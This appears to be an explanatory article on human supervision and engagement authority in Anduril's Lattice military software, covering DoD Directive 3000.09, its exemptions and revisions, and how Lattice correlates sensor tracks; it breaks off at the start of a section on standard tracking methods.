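# Human supervision and engagement authority in Anduril's Lattice

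## What Lattice is and what human control of a weapon means

Lattice is the command-and-control and autonomy software of Anduril Industries, an American defence company founded in 2017. It combines data from radars, cameras, sonars and other sensors into one picture of what is moving in an area, shows that picture to operators, and passes orders to drones, interceptors and other machines. The US military uses it mainly against small drones. Anduril is also adapting it to direct uncrewed aircraft that carry missiles.

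Some of the machines connected to Lattice are weapons, so it matters at which points between the first radar return and the explosion a person makes a decision. US policy addresses this only in general terms. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation, so the phrase gives little guidance until someone works through the steps of an actual engagement.

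### What Lattice connects and what an operator sees

Anduril's *Building with Lattice*, the introduction to the company's documentation for outside programmers, groups the components that plug into Lattice as integrations, data services and apps. An integration connects outside equipment, such as a radar or a robot, to the software. A data service processes data in the background; one of Anduril's examples is correlation, the judgement that two reports or tracks refer to the same object. Apps are the part people use to watch, plan and give orders. Because so much of this is modular, two Lattice installations may have different parts. Anduril's *The Lattice API* warns developers that interfaces still in beta may not be widely available across installations.

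Lattice relies mainly on two kinds of data record, entities and tasks. An entity represents anything of interest to an operator, and Anduril's *Entities overview* includes vessels, drones, signal detections and control zones drawn on a map. A task is a structured order. According to Anduril's *Tasks overview*, a machine, a service, a group or a human can accept a task, and each task has a field for whoever initiated it, either an operator or an integration. The format therefore allows a program to give orders to a person, or to a machine with no person between them. The format alone does not determine whether any installation lets a program give orders to a weapon without a person between them.

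The operator sees all this on a map. Anduril showed reporters a simulated one in May 2023. Defense One's *New Software Aims to Allow Fewer Troops to Manage More Drones* described blips that represented drones and crewed aircraft, and software that could indicate to the operator whether a new arrival was hostile. That label matters because an operator who later approves a shot may be relying on it.

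A person can depend on Lattice without ever opening it, because Lattice can feed a map that isn't Anduril's own. *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (Seapower, 2026), an Anduril press release, describes an example from Lanternfish, a demonstration of Australian, British and American undersea technology. A sonar picked up an underwater drone, an Anduril seabed device passed the track to Lattice, and seconds later a US Navy operator saw it on the Navy's own command-and-control system, which Lattice was feeding.

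### Command and control, and mission autonomy

Anduril sells Lattice as two main products, Lattice Command and Control and Lattice for Mission Autonomy (company profile in Built In's *Anduril Lattice Solutions*). The first turns sensor data into a shared picture and helps staff act on it. The second, which Anduril launched in May 2023, lets one operator direct many machines at once.

Large military drones have traditionally needed people to fly them, work their cameras and interpret what they send back. With Mission Autonomy, the operator gives a team of machines an aim and the software divides it into tasks. Chris Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, complained to reporters at the launch that uncrewed formations had too many people in them and "way too many loops", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. Brian Schimpf, the chief executive, told the same reporters that the idea was to put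 the training and tactics of human pilots into software, and another Anduril engineer described tacticians working out "plays" in simulation before combat. Some of the human judgement therefore moves from the mission to its preparation, when nobody yet knows what the particular target will look like.

Mission autonomy is also distinct from flight autonomy, the software that handles take-off, level flight, navigation between waypoints and landing. Prus, in *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software*, relays Anduril's account of that distinction and of its own setbacks. The company found problems in its first approach, rebuilt the product, and lost a round of the Air Force's competition in mid-2025. It had also needed to explain better why its software took specific actions during tests. A supervisor who doesn't know why a machine is taking an action is less able to judge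 whether to stop it.

### Where Lattice is in use

Counter-drone defence is the most settled use of Lattice. The US Army chose Lattice in November 2025 as the fire-control software for its mobile counter-drone programme (ASDNews, *Anduril Selected for US Army's Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver Program*, 2025). In March 2026 Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates counter-drone work across the US government, made it the common command-and-control platform (Scher, *Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses*, 2026). The task force's first order is worth $87 million. The contract behind it can reach $20 billion over ten years, which the U.S. Army (2026) describes as a maximum and not a commitment. The Anvil-M counter-drone weapon also draws on Lattice (Demarest, *Anduril unveils Anvil-M counter-drone kit that can defeat smaller UAS*, 2023).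 Steelfin, a family of surface-to-air interceptors, was still a proposal in October 2026 (Singsit, *Anduril unveils Steelfin surface-to-air interceptor family*, 2026).

The YFQ-44A, or Fury, is an uncrewed fighter that Anduril builds for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. The Y marks a prototype; the production aircraft is the FQ-44. The aircraft is in production, and Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reported in October 2026 that a fighter pilot had given one high-level directives from the air. The Air Force wants at least 500 aircraft of the programme's first series by 2032, including those from a rival maker, according to Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*. Lattice for Mission Autonomy first flew on the YFQ-44A on 24 February 2026, but the Air Force buys the aircraft and the software separately,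 so what is true of the Fury is not necessarily true of Lattice. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists Anduril as one of six suppliers of mission autonomy, with the choice of a primary supplier due by summer 2027.

### From detection to assessment

Suppose a small drone is flying towards an air base. Detection happens when a radar picks up a return that stands out from the background. In tracking, software links successive returns into a track, a running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. Classification determines what the object is and whose side it is on. The track's disposition describes whose side the object is on, such as friendly, hostile or unknown. The next step is deciding whether to attack and with which effector, the military's word for anything that acts on a target, from a jammer to a missile. Engagement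 covers the launch and everything the effector does until it hits or misses. Assessment determines whether the drone is gone, and so whether to fire again.

Soldiers call such a sequence a kill chain. Anduril's announcements describe a similar sequence with fewer steps. *IATF-401 Selects Lattice as Enterprise Tactical Command and Control Platform for C-UAS*, an Anduril announcement reproduced by COTS Journal, lists "detection, tracking, classification, and engagement" and says the whole sequence takes seconds. The list has no separate step for the decision to engage, on which human control mostly depends. That decision could be part of "engagement", so the omission doesn't show how the software works.

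### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person approves. At the air base, the software proposes an interceptor for a hostile track, and the interceptor stays in its launcher until the operator clicks to approve the launch.

With a human on the loop, the system can act by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Close-in guns on warships work this way in automatic mode. They fire on an incoming object whose speed and course meet preset criteria, unless the crew orders them to hold fire.

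With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in once the weapon is active. For example, a sea mine may detonate under a passing ship weeks after a crew laid it. Somebody still chose which channel to mine, but the three terms describe only what a person can do after the system has started running.

They are handy words, and too coarse for a system with six steps. Here is an invented counter-drone battery, which does not describe any particular Lattice installation:

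| Step | Who does what | Human's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection and tracking | Software alone, too fast for anyone to review | Out of the loop |
| Classification | Software sets the disposition; the operator can change it | On the loop |
| Decision | The operator approves each launch | In the loop |
| Engagement | The interceptor steers itself; the operator can call it off | On the loop |
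| Assessment | Software reports a miss; the operator approves any second shot | In the loop |

A salesman could truthfully call this battery "human in the loop", but a critic could correctly answer that the operator approves a picture no person helped make.

The labels also don't specify how long the operator has to decide. If the drone flies at 40 metres a second and the radar detects it 3 kilometres away, it arrives in 75 seconds. If tracking and classification take 15 seconds and the interceptor must launch 30 seconds before the drone arrives, the operator has 30 seconds to decide. Six drones arriving at once leave five seconds for each decision, but the label is still "in the loop". In its counter-drone announcement, Anduril presents a single operator managing several threats simultaneously as a benefit.

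The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, picked Anduril's Lattice for Mission Autonomy software for Replicator, a programme to field thousands of uncrewed systems. In a statement carried by ASDNews, *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy* (2024), Anduril says such software must handle conditions that include "disrupted or denied" communications. An operator who has lost the radio link can neither approve a shot nor stop one, so what the machine does then depends on the instructions people gave it beforehand.

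Official statements show the same mixture. After a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target in mid-2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* stated that these aircraft will not autonomously employ weapons and that only a human operator can decide to release one. In the same release, General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the pilot approves the shot and the aircraft carries out the steps that follow. But how much the pilot decides depends on the parameters, which the Air Force did not specify. They could limit the aircraft to one target the pilot has picked out, or let it fire at any aircraft in a block of sky for the next ten minutes, which would be closer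 to a standing permission than to a decision about a target.

Outside experts have the same difficulty. In the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026), the legal scholar Gerald Mako calls Lattice's design on the Fury "human-on-the-loop", but explains that the AI only proposes actions and does not independently authorise or execute lethal force. By the ordinary definitions, that is a human in the loop, at least for the decision to fire. Mako may well mean that the operator supervises the whole mission and approves the use of weapons within it, which would be a sensible arrangement that neither label fully describes.

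Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes that the human's role should depend on the stakes of each action. A machine could gather more sensor data or reposition itself on its own, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval. Oktenli also points out that any scheme that judges each step separately can miss a series of individually harmless steps that add up to a harmful result. For example, a drone that moves on its own to the only spot from which it can attack has already narrowed the choice its operator will face.

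### Engagement authority

Engagement authority is the delegated right to order or permit the use of a weapon against a target, which is distinct from the act of approving a shot on a screen. Commanders hold it first and may keep it or delegate it, in air defence sometimes as far down as the crew of a single launcher. Rules of engagement set the circumstances in which forces may use this authority, and commonly leave units the right to defend themselves.

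Air defenders adjust this permission from hour to hour through the weapons control status. Under weapons hold, crews fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under weapons tight, they may fire at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under weapons free, they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Moving from tight to free therefore makes every unknown track a permissible target.

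None of this determines how much a machine does. A soldier with a shoulder-launched missile can be under weapons free and still make each decision alone, and an automatic gun can be under weapons tight if it fires only on tracks with a hostile disposition. Software such as Lattice can show the current status, let only certain users approve a launch, and block launch orders under weapons hold, but it cannot create the permission to fire. If a system fires by itself, any authority for that shot came from whoever ordered or allowed that mode, and there may have been none.

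Oktenli takes a stricter view, arguing that when a system acts by default and finishes before its supervisor can intervene, the action "was, in practice, taken without authority". That seems too strong, because a commander who knowingly puts a gun in automatic mode against incoming missiles has authorised its shots in advance, even if the crew cannot react in time to stop them. The argument has more force when the commander agreed to automatic fire on the understanding that an operator would catch mistakes. If the operator never has time to catch them, the commander has delegated more than he or she intended. Oktenli proposes that future systems include a check outside the AI system, at the point of action, that aborts a high-stakes action if authorisation does not arrive in time. The proposal does not describe what Lattice does.

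### What the public evidence consists of

Anduril's developer documentation is the most exact source, because outside programmers have to build working software from it. It shows what Lattice can represent and transmit, but not which features a given unit has switched on. The company reserves its test environments, which run on notional data, for "qualified developers".

Company statements go further and call for more caution. Anduril says that Lattice "automates fire control" for the Army and that it achieved four kills out of four in a seven-day trial at Yuma. Fire control means aiming and timing a weapon, which a computer can do while a person still gives the order, and Anduril did not say who approved the four shots. Trade outlets reprint such statements whole, so several articles can have the same single source. *US Army, Anduril reach deal on IBCS Maneuver programme*, written by Munoz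 for the defence publisher Janes, also takes its description of the automated fire control from the company's statement.

Official releases are more reliable on contracts and declared policy because they publicly commit the government, though the officials who write them also want to show a programme going well. Outside legal analysts such as Mako test the declared design against the law of armed conflict. Mako cautions that nobody can assume consistent compliance, and lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, among the problems that good design does not remove.

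Armed forces largely keep secret whether a particular site lets Lattice launch an interceptor automatically, who there may approve a shot, and which rules of engagement apply that week. Knowing these details would answer most questions about human control. Armed forces have reason to withhold them, because an attacker who knew the rules would know how close a drone could come before anyone was allowed to shoot at it.

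## What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. It doesn't use the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". It sets requirements for all the weapons it covers, and senior officials must review some of them. It covers non-lethal force, so it applies to jammers as well as missiles. It excludes mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that isn't a weapon system. The last exclusion matters for Lattice because people disagree about whether command software is a weapon system.

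### Who selects the target

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". Target selection means identifying a particular target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A weapon can therefore detect, track and classify a drone without being autonomous. It becomes autonomous if it can also select that drone for engagement without an operator selecting it first.

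An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon has malfunctioned. Nobody has to approve a shot. The definition doesn't specify how closely the operator must watch or how much damage is unacceptable, but a stop button that works only after the interceptor has hit the wrong aircraft would plainly not be enough.

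A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. As long as the operator keeps control of that selection, software may run almost the whole kill chain. It may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets, choose when to fire and steer the munition to impact.

The selection has to be fairly specific. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a target group, but a class of targets or a model of aircraft does not. An operator who clicks on six drones on a map has therefore selected a group. A weapon would be autonomous if it carried out an operator's order to shoot down any drone of a certain model, or a pilot's permission to fire at whatever enters a block of sky in the next ten minutes, because neither person has selected a specific target or group.

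The word "intended" makes the boundary less firm than it looks. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets they selected. The same missile could hit something nobody chose if fired carelessly, so its category depends partly on how crews use it. Tan (2026) argues for updating these definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* and complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

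The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, supervised autonomous weapons with a human on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons with a human out of the loop. These equivalences are approximate, because once the operator has selected the target, a semi-autonomous weapon may determine when to fire without further approval.

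### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

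Because the directive includes commanders, the decision to put a gun in automatic mode can count as human judgement, even though nobody approves the individual shots. The Congressional Research Service reads the duty this way, saying that human judgement doesn't require manual control of the weapon, only broader involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed". It also quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ even between functions of the same weapon.

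Officials have sometimes described the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official cites Directive 3000.09 for the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop" whenever the department uses autonomous capabilities. The directive doesn't say this. It defines weapons that need no operator after activation, sets out how officials approve them, and exempts some of them from the senior review, all of which would be pointless if a person had to approve every shot.

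The official may have been describing practice. A commander or a service can impose a stricter rule than the directive does. The Air Force, for example, has declared that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon from its uncrewed fighters. But whoever imposes such a rule can relax it without changing the directive.

### The senior review

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding.

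At the development stage these officials examine a design and a set of plans. They must verify that:

- the design allows appropriate human judgement;
- the weapon will complete its engagements within a period and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend;
- its selection logic and planned use take account of risks to people and things other than the target;
- safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity reduce the chance and consequences of failure;
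- there are plans for realistic testing and for following the department's AI ethics principles;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before a weapon is fielded, the officials need evidence that it has been tested under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. Developers must have demonstrated that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that its controls, training and doctrine allow people to exercise the required judgement. The officials also need a full legal review and a way to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

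Formal development starts fairly late, after the preliminary design review in smaller programmes. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that the policy does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes early prototypes and field experiments. Breaking Defense gave the Collaborative Combat Aircraft as an example of a programme then at that stage; Anduril's aircraft for it has since gone into production. Fielding has a wide definition that includes putting a prototype into operational use, so calling a weapon a prototype does not avoid the review if troops rely on it.

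A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the approval no longer covers it. Turning an existing non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one also requires a review, unless an exemption applies. The directive doesn't specify how to measure a substantial difference, which matters a lot for a weapon whose software changes every few weeks. A working group of officials can advise when a service asks.

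The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need", but not the separate duties on human judgement, testing and training. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), an analysis of the annual defence bill, explains that the department must now notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, in unclassified form, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. It points out a gap in this requirement, since the department need not notify Congress again if a waiver runs past its expected end. An earlier law requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

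The public usually cannot tell whether a system passed the review, was exempt or received a waiver. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review process for any particular weapon.

### The four exemptions

The directive exempts these systems from the senior review, in this order:

1. Semi-autonomous weapon systems that have no mode in which they are intended to work as autonomous ones.
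2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems that select and engage materiel targets for local defence, to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks. They must be defending installations with personnel, or platforms with personnel on board.
3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems that select and engage materiel targets to defend operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels.
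4. Autonomous weapon systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, in accordance with the department's policy on non-lethal weapons.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on every mode the weapon has. If an engineer adds a setting that lets the weapon pick its own targets, the exemption no longer applies, even if most units leave the setting off. The new mode would have to qualify under one of the other three exemptions.

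The exemption for local defence matters most for counter-drone systems. One of its conditions is that the weapon target "materiel", which broadly means military equipment, so a gun that selects people as targets is not exempt. But a crewed aircraft is also equipment, and the condition does not limit the exemption to uncrewed targets. An air-defence battery that fires automatically on attacking jets would therefore seem to qualify. If so, it could enter service without the senior officials having examined how it distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

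The glossary does not define "time-critical" or "saturation". In ordinary military use, a time-critical attack leaves very little time to respond, and a saturation attack brings more weapons than the defenders can handle at once. The operator at the air base had 30 seconds to decide about one approaching drone, or five seconds each for six. Six drones look like an attempt at saturation. It is arguable whether a single drone is time-critical, because the directive gives no time limit in seconds. There must also be an attempted attack, and a drone that circles the base taking photographs may not be attempting one.

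The exemption also depends on what the weapon protects. An installation must have personnel, so an unattended radar site would not qualify. The weapon can defend the installation from elsewhere over a network, but the directive doesn't specify how far away it can be before the defence stops being local. For ships, vehicles and aircraft with people on board, the weapon may be on the platform or connected to it by a network. Infantry walking across open country are neither an installation nor a platform, so the exemption does not obviously cover a weapon that protects them.

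Finally, an operator must supervise the weapon and be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. This is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the exemption, which the Pentagon wrote for attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle shot by shot. An operator can notice that something is badly wrong and order the whole battery to cease fire, but it may be impossible to check every target in a swarm at five seconds a target.

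The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels is looser because it doesn't require the defence to be local or the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. A supervised gun protecting a robot boat could qualify even if a single attacker were approaching slowly. The exemption for non-lethal force doesn't require a supervising operator. It could cover a jammer that selects a drone and cuts its radio link without human help, but it would not cover the same system if it were connected to an interceptor missile.

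All four exemptions depend on the weapon's intended use. Commanders may not use a weapon outside its exemption, or modify it to operate that way, without specific approval. Acquisition rules must require programmes to document why a weapon is exempt before development and again before fielding. Exempt weapons must still pass the ordinary acquisition process and a legal review, and remain subject to the directive's general duties.

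### Testing, controls and training

Tests must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour. Software changes made after the initial operational tests need appropriate testing to ensure that they have not weakened important safety features. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in design or environment that call for more tests. For example, a weapon tested over an empty desert range might need more tests before it defends a base next to a civilian airport.

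The weapon's controls must be understandable to trained operators and make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. They must also show the system's status and include clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the weapon's technology and data sources. Anduril has admitted that it needed to explain its mission software's choices better. The admission concerned an Air Force competition, but the same difficulty would make that requirement hard to meet.

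The services must certify that operators have trained well enough to exercise appropriate judgement. They must also review training and doctrine periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do, including when an enemy is interfering with it. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of simultaneous engagements per operator, leaving both to testing, training and the reviewers' judgement.

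The directive incorporates the department's AI ethics principles, but compliance with them seems to be uneven. A congressional watchdog found in October 2026 that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines (reported in Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The finding does not establish that any weapon breached Directive 3000.09.

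### When communications fail or an engagement runs over

Weapons must complete engagements within a time, area and other limits consistent with what commanders and operators intend. If a weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. For example, an interceptor that chases a drone past the edge of its permitted area must break off or get operator input. If jamming has cut its radio link, it must break off.

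The current directive has no separate rule for lost communications. It lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It says this means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, and expressly does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". An autonomous weapon that loses contact while operating within its limits may therefore be allowed to continue, if its approval and orders permit it.

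Weapons in the other two categories have less freedom. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact can still attack the targets its operator selected, but its design must not let it choose new ones. A supervised weapon must let its operator intervene even during a failure, including one caused by degraded communications. If its only stop command travels over a radio link that an enemy can jam, it probably does not meet the definition unless it also stops by itself when the link drops. The directive doesn't state this consequence, but it matters for networked defence, where the operator, sensor and launcher may be far apart.

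### From 2012 to 2023

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The department revised it in January 2023, largely because its rules require it to reissue, update or cancel directives every ten years. Horowitz called the result "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023), and Lawfare also described it as not very different in substance from the original.

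The revision added the advisory working group, the AI ethics principles, and a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to intervention by a "human operator", which the revision shortened to "operator". The change probably has little effect, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

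Other edits did alter the rules. The 2023 version added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and added networked defence to the existing exemption for defending installations and crewed platforms. It also dropped an explicit rule that, if communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform could not select and engage a target that no authorised operator had already selected. Much of that rule's effect survives in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, but designers now have to infer the prohibition.

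### Memorandum 11 and its deadline

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war, as the administration also calls the secretary of defense, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update and requires the secretary to review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

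The memorandum requires the update to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and to be consistent with a broader policy of faster adoption and reliable, controllable AI. It does not prescribe new definitions or exemptions. Controllability here means being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop, so a revision could follow the memorandum without requiring a person to approve each shot.

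The order followed a dispute over autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes coercive steps the Pentagon took against the AI company Anthropic in February and March, after the company refused to drop contract safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego then questioned the "compressed" timetable for the new directive and asked how the Pentagon would prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon by then, told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys, but he also wanted Congress to pass a law on the human role in decisions about force.

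By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no revised directive had become public, so the January 2023 text is still the published policy. The Pentagon may be late, or may have finished a version it has not released. The fiscal 2024 defence act requires it to tell the defence committees of any change within 30 days, so Congress could know of a revision before the public does.

### Related rules in 2026

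Congress has been working on its own rules. Basumallik and colleagues reported in July 2026 that the House version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would give the Pentagon a year to update its autonomous-weapons policy. The new policy would need procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating a use of force. A record of who was responsible would be useful after an accident, when an approval on one screen may have depended on a label applied elsewhere.

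The House draft would also require guidelines for AI that only supports or recommends decisions about force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* lists "engagement recommendation" among the functions the draft covers. The directive's categories depend on who selects the target, so they give less weight to how strongly a recommendation influences the operator's choice.

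The Senate draft is more detailed. NOTUS reported that it would write some of the directive's testing rules into law, require reports on incidents involving autonomous weapons, and prohibit the use of AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement. The draft does not define that judgement, so the term would remain flexible in law. The final bill may differ from both drafts. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a separate bill from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would also set review and verification requirements for autonomous weapons.

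Recent Pentagon orders on counter-drone weapons have favoured speed. In a memorandum of 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks, and he aimed to shorten safety reviews (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). His updated guidance, issued in a corrected copy dated 5 November, tells officials to record a delay or a denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which chose Lattice as its common command platform (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Under the correction, completed legal reviews go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. Nothing in this reporting suggests that the memoranda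 change Directive 3000.09's tests, but they do make it more awkward for an official to refuse a request or ask for more time for testing.

Targeting doctrine may be moving in the same direction, though the public evidence is thin. According to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had revised its doctrine on choosing targets and expected AI to take a larger role. Life.ru is a Russian news site with state funding, and its second-hand summary is too weak a basis for concluding that the doctrine lets software select a target without an operator.

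## How Lattice turns sensor reports into tracks

The directive's semi-autonomous category depends on an operator selecting the target, and on a Lattice map the operator does this by selecting a track. If the software has combined reports about two drones into one track, even a careful operator may send an interceptor at the wrong drone.

Anduril describes the records behind these tracks in some detail but hasn't published the algorithm that combines those records. The standard tracking method shows what any such algorithm has to do and how it can fail, though Lattice may do some of it differently.

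### From a sensor report to an entity

Suppose a radar near the air base picks up a drone. The radar's integration, the software that connects it to Lattice, publishes an entity. Anduril requires every entity to have an identifier, an expiry time and the name of the integration. A track also needs a position and a few military details, including the disposition. The interface for outside developers accepts objects with locations, not raw radar echoes, so the radar or its integration has usually done some tracking before Lattice receives anything.

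Camera reports are harder to turn into tracks, because a single camera measures direction well and distance badly. Anduril's *Entity* (2025), a full description of the record, includes a "line of bearing" for tracks that don't yet have a 3D position. This is a ray from the sensor towards the object, with an optional estimate of the range. Two cameras in different places can fix a position where their rays cross. But if two drones fly at the same height, the four rays cross in four places, and only two of the crossings contain a drone. Each of the other two also lies on a ray from both cameras, so it looks like a real object.

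No person takes part in these first steps. According to Anduril's *Principles*, the company's first Sentry surveillance towers ran computer vision and sensor fusion onboard to triage suspected threats "independent of a human operator".

As the drone moves, the integration keeps publishing the entity under the same identifier. Anduril's *Publish entity* explains that Lattice accepts an update only if its source time is later than the one on record. The integration owns the entity, so an operator can't edit or delete it directly. Operators can override certain fields and change which tracks Lattice treats as the same object.

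### What the record contains

These are the parts of the record that bear most on whether a track is right:

| Field | What it records | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provenance | The integration, data type and source behind the entity, and when the source last changed the data | Any source other than the primary one |
| Location uncertainty | The likely size and shape of the error in position and velocity | Whether the sensor's estimate of its own error is right |
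| Track quality | A score from 0 to 15, or nothing | How to calculate the score |
| Sensor hits | A combined count of detections | Whether the detections were independent |
| Last measurement time | When a sensor last measured the object | Where the object has gone since |
| Correlation | Which entities Lattice treats as one object, and which it must keep apart | The reason for the match |
| Relationships | Links to other entities, such as the sensors tracking this one | When Lattice creates a "merged from" link |

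The "merged from" link is the least clear of these, because Anduril lists it without a description. Its name suggests that it connects a combined record to the records that went into it, which would help anyone trying to reconstruct a mistake. Anduril's *Get entity*, which was current in December 2026, still includes the provenance, tracking, correlation and relationship components. It also has a more detailed component for position and motion, which Anduril prefers for tracks. Developers should fill in either the old component or the new one, because filling in both can produce conflicting data.

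Location uncertainty matters most for fusion. It holds a covariance matrix, a grid of numbers that gives the variance of the error along each axis (the square of the typical error) and how errors on different axes vary together. A radar often measures distance better than direction, so the region where the drone might be is a long thin ellipse across the line of sight. Anduril lets developers who don't know the full matrix fill in only its diagonal (the variances). That removes the ellipse's tilt and makes it fatter, so the software may consider matches in places where the radar had ruled the drone out.

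Link 16, a military data network that Lattice can take tracks from, uses the same scale as Lattice's track quality score to grade how accurately a track's position is known. If Lattice's score measures the same thing, a track could score 15 and still have the wrong disposition.

### Who can join and separate tracks

When Lattice treats several entities as one object, they form a correlation set. Normally, one is the primary, which represents the whole set, and the others are secondaries. *Entity* gives no rule for choosing the primary, which could matter a lot if one member is friendly and another is hostile.

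Either software or a person can correlate tracks or decorrelate them, and the record shows which of them made a correlation. Anduril gives the example of an automatic correlator that joins two tracks, which a user then decides represent different objects. The user decorrelates them, and Lattice preserves that decision so that the correlator can't join them again.

The record has no entry for a proposed match awaiting approval, so automatic matches seem to take effect at once, leaving the operator to notice and undo bad ones. In weapons-control terms, the operator is "on the loop" for correlation, even if the same person is "in the loop" for the decision to fire.

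An operator's correction doesn't always win, either. Lattice runs as a network of nodes, and each correlation or decorrelation is either local to one node or global. Local decisions outrank global ones whoever made them, and manual decisions outrank automated ones only within the same mode. The order of precedence is therefore:

1. manual and local;
2. automated and local;
3. manual and global;
4. automated and global.

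Suppose an operator at the air base separates two tracks and shares the decision globally. If software at a neighbouring base has joined the same two tracks locally, the neighbour's map will still show one object. If two global decisions of this kind conflict, the later one spreads through the network, but the node that made the earlier one keeps its own version. This is sensible for units that lose contact with each other, but it means that two operators discussing "the track north of the runway" may be looking at different maps.

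### The standard method

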